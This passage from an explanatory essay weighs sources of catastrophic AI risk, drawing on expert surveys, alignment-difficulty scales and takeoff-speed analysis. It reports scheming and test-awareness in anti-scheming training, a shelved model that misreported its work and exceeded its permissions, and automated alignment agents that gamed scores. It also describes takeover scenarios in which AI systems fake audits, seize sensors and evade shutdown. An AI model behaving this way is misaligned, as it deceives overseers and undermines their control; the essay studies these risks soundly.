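The five scenarios also don't match the four sources of risk compared here. The third, about easily measured goals, resembles Critch's production web, which some people would call structural. None of the five is about a mistake. A nuclear war that began with a faulty warning would fit the war scenario only if people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause; otherwise it would fall under "other". The survey is good evidence that safety researchers in 2020 disagreed about the most likely route to disaster, but weaker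 evidence that misalignment deserved half the total, especially since many respondents worked at organisations founded out of concern about misaligned AI.

### A 2025 panel's estimates for the next five years

Saeri and colleagues published a more recent and broader comparison in June 2026, for which they recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

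For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. The table gives the average probability the experts assigned to catastrophic harm for six of the 24 risks.

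| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 71 |

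The figure of 17% for misalignment comes from adding back the eight points by which mitigations reduced it to 9%.

In the table, the "weapons and cyberattacks" category is the clearest case of misuse, and "competitive dynamics" is the clearest structural risk. "Power centralization" could be either misuse or a structural risk. A general who uses AI to seize a country is misusing it, but wealth and influence could also become concentrated among the owners of AI without anyone planning a takeover. The "dangerous capabilities" category includes mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and unintended failures, so it doesn't fit under a single source.

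Mistakes are spread over several of the panel's categories. The closest is "lack of capability or robustness", which means that an AI system fails to work reliably. With mitigations, the panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five risks stayed above 10%. Lack of capability or robustness was not among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%, the same range as misalignment, at 9%. These estimates support DeepMind's view that severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misalignment less than one might expect, although DeepMind had a much higher bar for severe harm in mind.

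The study's widely repeated "top five" leaves out misalignment, although the panel thought misalignment more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment is missing because Saeri and colleagues chose the five by average severity across all five levels of harm. A risk can score highly on that measure if experts expect a great deal of moderate harm from it. The top five averages were also very close, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

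### Why the panel's order is not settled

The five intervals in the table overlap so much that they all contain 17.5%. They measure only how much each average might have changed with a different sample of experts, and the experts as a group could be wrong by much more than that.

Each risk also had a different group of raters, because respondents rated only the areas in which they claimed expertise. Misalignment had 125 raters, while environmental harm had only 34. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. If cybersecurity specialists overstate cyberattacks by more than alignment researchers overstate misalignment, the order in the table could be wrong even if each average accurately reflects its raters' views.

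One question avoids this problem, because all the experts could choose from the full list. Asked which three risks concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralization and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. A trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, gives 18% for misalignment. Its figures need some caution, because it names fraud as the most common choice, while the paper names weapons and cyberattacks. Misuse and concentrated power have a small lead in these answers, but people may choose a risk because it already affects them or is often in the news.

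Overlap between the categories also makes the comparison harder. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study defines competitive dynamics in terms of a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, so any resulting disaster would probably belong under another heading as well. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also defines misalignment broadly, including AI that acts against ethical standards, whether or not it seeks power.

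The panel had no rule for choosing between immediate and necessary causes. One expert asked whether to estimate the total harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. A cyberattack that would have happened anyway counts in full toward the total but adds nothing to the extra harm.

The five published probabilities, which total about 90%, cannot be added to find the chance that at least one of the five risks causes a catastrophe, because the sum may count the same disaster several times and one disaster may make another more likely. For the same reason, dividing one probability by the total would not give that risk's share. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warn against combining the figures.

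The $100 billion threshold may matter most. Both a wave of cybercrime that kills no one and a misaligned system that kills a million people could pass it. Saeri and colleagues first planned to use $10 billion, but raised the figure because some risks already do more damage than that every year. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks came from expensive attacks with few deaths, and that everyone who rated misalignment had mass death in mind. If we counted only catastrophes with mass death, misalignment would lead by about 17% to 10.5%.

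The other kinds of harm are no easier to compare. A permanent authoritarian regime counts as catastrophic, the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths. An expert who thought AI was likely to create such a regime could not indicate that it would be worse than a very costly cyberattack.

Even experts who rated the same risk disagreed, above all about the chance of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, because there are no past cases on which to base estimates. Some experts who commented on misalignment expected serious harm from deceptive systems. Others thought that current AI has no goals of its own, and that any harm would come from values people had built into it.

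The panel's results show that specialists in AI risk put misuse, concentrated power, misalignment and competition in roughly the same range for the years to 2030, with no clear leader, but they don't support a full ranking. The specialists were not forecasters with a proven record, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Because the question covered only five years, the answers also reflect little of the risk from sources that people expect to grow later.

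### What AI researchers worry about

Only a small minority of people who work on AI specialise in its risks. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how much concern various scenarios deserved. Most respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes (86%), dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73%), and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%).

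These answers rank misuse high, but they measure concern, which combines how likely a problem seems, how bad it would be and how soon it might happen. Almost everyone could worry about deepfakes while thinking them very unlikely to kill a million people.

AI Impacts also used differently worded questions to ask for the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but the result suggests that describing a particular route can make people think it more likely. A ranking could change in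 the same way if one source were described vividly and another vaguely.

In a University College London survey of AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about surveillance or job losses because those seem nearly certain. The result therefore doesn't show how likely the other 97% thought extinction was, and it doesn't contradict the probabilities that AI Impacts collected.

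Some of the disagreement may reflect how much researchers know about the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that 78% agreed technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking AI. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might become more worried if they studied the arguments, or they might have avoided the subject because they already thought it was unimportant.

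Field found that his respondents fell into two broad groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. This division matters for the ranking because a tool can be misused or fail but would not try to take over. Field did not ask how likely each source was to cause a catastrophe, so his survey helps explain the disagreement but does not show which group is right.

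### What safety leaders want to fund

In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees whether people working on such risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems. They published the answers of 59 attendees, scored from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%, and the question did not separate the causes.

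The attendees were answering a question about where to put the next unit of resources, and the largest risk is not always the best place for it. Their responses therefore don't show that safety leaders now think human takeover is more dangerous than AI takeover. One attendee said that their answers mostly reflected which problems were neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and more on authoritarian states because those agencies might help to create them.

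The question also left unclear whether the total budget was fixed. If it was, more money for one problem would have to come from another. Otherwise, an attendee could vote for more of everything. A critic in the online discussion of the survey suggested that attendees had read the question both ways, which might explain the slightly negative score for misalignment.

Attendees who gave even odds of AI being able to do more than 90% of existing jobs by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover. Those who expected it later leaned towards less, and they account for almost all of the negative average. A different mix of attendees could therefore have made the average positive.

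The same critic argued that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle and given them widely read memos that recommended work on human takeover. He guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. One of the organisers accepted that the memos could have had some effect but thought it smaller than the critic implied, because attendees' own votes had made many of the memos prominent and many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them.

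Another commenter listed groups whose views differ from that circle's, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and people at MIRI. An attendee thought about half of the groups on the list were decently represented. The survey is therefore most useful as a record of where people in one influential network wanted to direct their next efforts.

### How forecasters compare AI with other dangers

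The surveys so far relied mainly on people who work on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting shorter-term questions. The participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The table gives median forecasts for the period to 2100. The expert figures come from specialists in each risk.

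| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' ranking depended on the number of deaths considered. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The specialists ranked AI first on both measures.

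The tournament does not rank the sources of risk within AI, because participants gave a single figure for AI as a whole. Christiano and Critch, by contrast, divided their personal estimates by route to catastrophe. The tournament's figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens can't be used as estimates of the risk from AI misuse either, because most of the wars and pandemics that participants had in mind may not have involved AI.

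Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the higher figure. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths as the panel's, which could explain much of the gap. Participants also made their forecasts before the rapid progress in AI between 2022 and 2025. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, so a panel of forecasters might have produced lower numbers even with the same threshold.

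Individual forecasts varied very widely around the medians. Even without the seven participants who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. For eight weeks they discussed the arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical one.

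The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of extinction or other very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore accepted that AI could eventually be disastrous but expected it to take much longer. Much of the disagreement is about when the danger would arrive, but in a survey that stops at 2030 or 2100 it looks like disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

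## How beliefs about the difficulty of alignment change the ranking

Forecasters disagree about how hard it will be to align AI, meaning to make very capable systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If alignment is easy, terrorists, dictators and competition may all be more dangerous than misaligned AI. If nobody can do it, misalignment is probably by far the greatest danger.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment is. In the optimistic one, alignment takes little more than existing techniques, such as training models on ratings of their answers from people, or from an AI model applying written principles (constitutional AI). The main risks would then be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries, and Anthropic expects structural risk to be among the largest. In the intermediate scenario, misaligned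 AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system more capable than they are, and so should not build one.

Anthropic does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It warns that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good behavior by current models is compatible with both.

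*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the range more finely, by which technique would be enough to align AI that could transform the world. The table groups these levels.

| Level | What would be enough | Main sources of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique | Misuse, and recklessness in choosing what to train for |
| 2–3 | Training on feedback from people or AI | Competition leads companies to train systems on crude goals, as in Critch's production web |
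| 4–7 | AI-assisted oversight, tools for reading a model's internal workings, or experiments on dangerous systems | Systems learn to deceive their overseers |
| 8–9 | New theory, or a replacement for current machine learning | A sudden jump in ability makes earlier techniques useless |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible |

In 2023, Martin thought that developers were using techniques from levels 2 and 3, and that these were plausibly what models like GPT-4 required, but that more capable models might require techniques from higher levels. The order of the levels is his own judgment, and he expects some steps to be much larger than others, especially those from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8.

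### The argument that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue for the optimistic end of this range in their essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's (2023) reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI model with raising a child. Parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through rewards, punishments and example, yet most children grow up reasonably well-behaved. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in a model, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, Belrose and Pope expect that training would dismantle the circuits involved and reuse them for something more useful. They also expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control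 the next.

The forum post *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a model's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He thinks the essay's arguments may fail for future AI that learns more like a brain than like today's language models. Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that her arguments hold whenever developers directly adjust a system's internal workings, even if the system doesn't resemble a language model.

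Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, commented that the argument about successive generations works only if each generation aligns the next. If developers can only prevent each new system from causing a catastrophe while they use it, the systems might all be waiting for work too difficult for people to check, and the argument would then fail.

Byrnes would think an AI takeover likely even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it. Someone who wanted to win a war, get rich or see what happens might build a system that relentlessly pursues one result. Whether people could then contain it would depend on regulation and the strength of their defenses. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately whether an adequate technique will exist and whether everyone who builds a dangerous system will use it.

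### How the chance of failure changes the order

In an invented example, misuse has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, structural risk 4% and mistakes 0.5%. Let *f* be the chance that alignment fails, whether because no technique works or because somebody does not use one. If a failure leads to a catastrophe 40% of the time, then

risk from misalignment = 0.4 × *f*

| Chance that alignment fails (*f*) | Risk from misalignment | Its place among the four sources |
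|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | Third |
| 12.5% | 5% | Tied for first with misuse |
| 50% | 20% | First, at four times the risk from misuse |

The three forecasters agree about everything except *f*. Misalignment overtakes mistakes when *f* passes 1.25%, structural risk at 10% and misuse at 12.5%. A forecaster who is unsure whether *f* is 5% or 20% therefore can't say whether misalignment ranks first or third.

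Byrnes's objection can make a large difference here. Suppose a forecaster gives only a 2% chance that no adequate technique will exist, but a 10% chance that, if one does exist, somebody fails to use it. The chance of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%. The risk from misalignment is then 4.7%, just behind misuse, although the forecaster is almost sure that the technical problem has a solution. If somebody skips the technique because of competition, counting necessary causes would also attribute the resulting catastrophes to structural risk.

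### How successful alignment could increase misuse

The example keeps the risk from misuse at 5% whether alignment is easy or hard. Martin similarly says that the risk of people misusing aligned AI does not depend on how hard it was to align, so he argues that misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is. But people can misuse aligned AI only if developers produce it, which is more likely if alignment is easy.

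Successful alignment would make the coups described earlier easier, because they depend on obedient AI. Pope has also argued that AI is easier to control than people and will by default give more power to large, well-resourced organisations. Someone who accepts his view of alignment therefore has a reason to worry more about who controls AI.

To add this link to the example, suppose that 3 percentage points of the risk from misuse do not depend on alignment, and that successful alignment brings a 4% chance of a catastrophic human takeover:

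risk from misuse = 3% + 4% × (1 − *f*)

| Chance that alignment fails (*f*) | Misalignment | Misuse | Sum of all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| 12.5% | 5% | 6.5% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 29.5% |

The risk from misalignment now matches the risk from misuse when *f* is about 16%. Better alignment still makes the world much safer in this example, because cutting *f* from 50% to 2% removes 19.2 percentage points of misalignment risk and adds 1.9 points of misuse risk. Succeeding at alignment would increase the total risk only if it brought more than a 40% chance of a catastrophic human takeover. The balance could also change for someone who thinks a human dictatorship would be much worse or much better than an AI takeover.

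The added risk would be smaller if the AI systems refused to help with a coup, so the value of alignment depends partly on whom they obey and what rules they follow.

### Training models not to scheme

Nobody can measure *f* directly because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, but researchers can test whether their techniques work on current models. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models not to scheme (pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims).

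OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught models a short set of rules against deception and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The tests, which other researchers had built independently, covered more than 180 situations. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

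In a separate test using conversations like those OpenAI's models have with ordinary users, the training reduced deception by less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says the two results are not directly comparable because the methods differ, and that it does not fully understand why the effect was smaller.

The training also made the models better at recognizing tests. A model schemed more when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and less when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. OpenAI notes that a model that has stopped scheming would look the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

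### Risk ratings and a shelved model

Developers also publish risk ratings for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that card, quotes Anthropic's rating as "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

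These ratings measure the danger from models in use now, and a developer has an interest in rating its own products favorably. A model can also be low-risk because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, even if nobody knows how to align its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than AI's abilities. He expects the risk to keep growing until something goes wrong, and thinks the lack of a disaster so far is only modest reassurance.

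In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model also did worse on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

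Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) links the problem to a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult work, but OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger that it would act without permission. The tests caught the problem before release, but they also showed that a newer model from a leading developer can be less well aligned than its predecessor.

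### Using AI to do alignment research

Belrose and Pope's hope that each generation of AI will help control the next depends on AI being good at alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, power-seeking and obeying harmful requests. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and used the scores to improve the next attempt.

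For all ten problems, the leading method also improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that these people covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

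In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment before Sonnet 5 began.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that the researchers reported as the best came from cheating attempts.

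All ten problems have tests that give a score, which makes them much easier to work on than a problem nobody knows how to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research depends heavily on judgments that people are bad at checking, such as what a set of tests implies about a more capable system. According to the paper, AIs doing this research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of them were scheming. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors would tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Studies by copies of one model might also share an error.

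### Why the same results persuade some people and not others

An optimist can read these results as ordinary engineering progress. Researchers found, measured and reduced problems, sometimes with help from AI, and OpenAI held back a model that failed its tests. A pessimist can reply that these systems were all too weak to take over, and that a system planning to betray people later would also try to pass the tests.

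Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why they can look at the same result and move by different amounts:

new odds of failure = old odds × P(result if alignment will fail) ÷ P(result if alignment will succeed)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large fall in measured scheming has a 90% chance if alignment will succeed and a 60% chance if it will fail. Observing that fall multiplies the odds of failure by two thirds. For the three forecasters in the first example, *f* falls from 2% to 1.3%, from 12.5% to 8.7%, and from 50% to 40%. The ranking changes only for the middle forecaster, for whom misalignment drops from a tie for first to third. A pessimist who thinks the fall was equally likely whether alignment will succeed or fail would not change *f*.

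Misalignment ties with misuse at 12.5%. To bring the most pessimistic of the three down to that level, a result would have to be seven times as likely if alignment will succeed as if it will fail. To get there, the optimist would need an equally strong result in the other direction.

A pessimist might be persuaded by a method that could detect a model's aims without relying on its behavior. To test the method, researchers could secretly train harmful goals into some models and ask other teams to find them. If the teams reliably found every planted goal, and then found no harmful goals in the most capable models, it would be harder to argue that those models were hiding any. Low rates of scheming would also be more persuasive if they persisted when models could not recognize a test, and after much more training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements persisted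 after such training.

An optimist should become more worried if a model that passed a developer's best tests turned out to have been pursuing a hidden plan. A run of new models that behaved worse despite more work on alignment would also count against the optimistic view. GPT-6.1 Astra is one such model, but a single case could be due to how OpenAI trained it to be persistent. Unauthorized actions by AI agents, covered in a later section, are also relevant, though an agent can break rules to finish a task without a hidden long-term aim.

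It could be easier to show that alignment is hard than to show that it is easy. Catching one model carrying out a long-term plan against its developers would show that current techniques can fail in the way pessimists fear, but no test on a system too weak to take over can fully show what a stronger one would do. Anthropic also expects that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot.

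## How the speed of AI progress and the number of leading actors change the ranking

If warning signs could appear suddenly, it matters how long people would have to respond and whether anyone could stop the leader. Rapid progress by a single leader makes a takeover by AI systems or the people who control them more likely. Slower progress among many competitors gives more weight to races, wars, terrorism and a gradual loss of human influence.

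### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days to months, and slow if it takes years or decades. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

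Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of about 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the leading defender of the gradual view, but says he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

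Steady progress can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, as the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* and the replies to it explain. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI adds output that triples every year. Over four years AI output rises from about 1 unit to 100, so total output roughly doubles, and slight growth in human output completes the doubling. The next year AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles again, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the total would double in the year when AI output went from 12.5 units to 125. AI would have added only about an eighth to total output over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

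One reply, apparently by Christiano, raises his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability is for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, and he puts the chance of a truly abrupt leap below 10%. He also expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would slow the takeoff.

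The test can also mislead in the other direction. An AI system might be able to break into military networks long before it changes how the world builds houses or grows food, so economic growth at its usual rate would not prove that a takeover is far away.

### How a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let an AI system, a company or a state dominate the world. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several hold comparable power.

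Faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI then speeds up research tenfold. The leader is then ahead by 30 months of progress at the old rate. Its rival still reaches the same point three months later, so the leader has only those three months to turn its advantage into control of weapons, computers or governments.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven ways AI systems might take control. A comment on the post discusses how much faster progress would help a leader. If everything sped up equally, including the spread of new methods to competitors, the leader would gain nothing from the speed, and a one-year lead would be much harder to keep. But methods spread through people and institutions, which AI may speed up less than research. Fast progress therefore probably makes a single winner more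 likely, by an unknown amount.

Nobody knows how big a lead an actor would need to defeat everyone else. It would arguably need a large fraction of the world's output or computing power, but Hitler commanded a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 and 20 years later had the power to cause more than ten million deaths. He got that power by winning control of a state, which a capable AI system or its owner might also try to do.

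One actor could win without a sudden jump in AI progress. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, lists Christiano and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting AI to change the world substantially before it reaches the critical level, with no discontinuity in its development. Of the two, only Kokotajlo expects a project to gain a decisive advantage.

### Which sources gain weight in each case

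The table shows which sources of risk become more important for each combination of speed and number of leading actors. The entries are tendencies, and every source remains possible in every cell.

| | One leading actor | Several comparable actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | AI takeover or human takeover, because nobody else has time to catch up or intervene | Takeover by several AI systems, skipped safety tests, and war started by a state that fears being overtaken |
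| **Slow progress** | Human takeover by a company or state with a lasting lead, or AI takeover by a system that gradually pulls ahead | Races, war, gradual disempowerment and widespread misuse, because many actors depend on AI for years |

If progress is fast and one developer is far ahead, that developer might have only weeks to discover that its system is misaligned, and nobody else would have a comparable system to use against it. If the system is obedient, the people controlling it could seize power before opponents organise. Whether the AI or the people controlling it are more likely to take over depends mainly on how hard alignment is. Terrorism becomes relatively less important because the most dangerous abilities have had little time to spread.

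Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI drives very rapid technological progress, problems will arrive faster than institutions can debate them or learn by trial and error. Aligned superintelligence might help, but some problems would arrive before it could. Forethought also thinks that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. A likely reason is that a country or company that already knows it will win has little to gain from sharing. Forethought therefore wants governments to create institutions and policies now to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

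Fast progress with several leaders could still end in AI takeover. In Critch's "flash economy", one of the scenarios Clarke and Martin compare, several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth among themselves. The outcome is the same as in his "production web" scenario, but people lose the ability to resist by the second year. Having several systems does not protect people in this scenario, because the systems reach their agreement without involving them.

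A leader that progresses slowly and has no close rival is under less pressure to cut corners and has more time to fix a misaligned system. It also has more time to buy up competitors, win over officials and make other countries dependent on it. In Kokotajlo's version of this scenario, the leader is an AI system rather than a company or state. It buys more hardware, improves itself and gradually outgrows its competitors until it can defeat them all.

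The structural pressures described earlier have the most time to take effect when progress is slow and there are many leading actors. The effect on misuse is less clear. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that a longer wait before an intelligence explosion would let today's AI abilities spread, so more people might be able to develop bioweapons, but biological defenses might also improve. It suggests that wider spread would do more good than harm overall.

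### Why slow progress does not rule out AI takeover

Five of the seven takeover scenarios in Clarke and Martin's comparison involve no sudden jump in ability, and four of those five involve many systems. These counts don't measure likelihood, but the 2020 survey of safety researchers described earlier gives some idea of it. Assuming that AI causes an existential catastrophe, respondents assigned an average probability of 16% to the scenario in which a single system suddenly becomes dominant, and 34% in total to two scenarios that Clarke and Martin classify as slow.

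In one slow-moving scenario, AI systems learn to make the world look good to the people judging them. A factory's system colludes with the system auditing it to report profits that don't exist. People notice, add more sensors and change the training. This seems to solve the problem, but each fix teaches the systems to produce more convincing reports. Eventually the systems can get the best scores by taking over the sensors and stopping anyone who interferes.

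In another scenario, AI systems with aims of their own behave well as long as people can switch them off. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes some of them malfunction, and the failures spread. Afterwards, people can no longer remove the remaining systems.

Researchers who expect slow progress often see it as a chance to learn, because many alignment problems would appear first in weaker systems and companies would have commercial reasons to fix them. But companies have the most reason to fix problems their customers can see. A social media company will change a feed that annoys its users, but may never learn about a harm that none of them notice. Small disasters could also damage the institutions needed to prevent a larger one. Slow progress should still lower the risk if developers can find hidden problems, but by much less if they can only correct visible behavior.

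Part of the change in ranking comes from how scenarios are classified. Clarke and Martin count Critch's production web as an AI takeover. Someone who predicts the same events as they do but classifies the production web as a structural risk will conclude that slow progress reduces misalignment's share of the risk.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI could improve the methods for building AI, and the better AI could then improve them further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this loop would have to be. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Progress in efficiency keeps accelerating, with no additional staff or chips, if

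*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when existing efficiency rises by 1%. It is low if good ideas become harder to find. A 1% rise in efficiency also raises AI's capabilities by *c*%, and each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up new improvements by *b*%. With invented values of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, *a* + *bc* is 0.8 and the acceleration dies out. If *c* were 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep speeding up, at least until one of the values fell.

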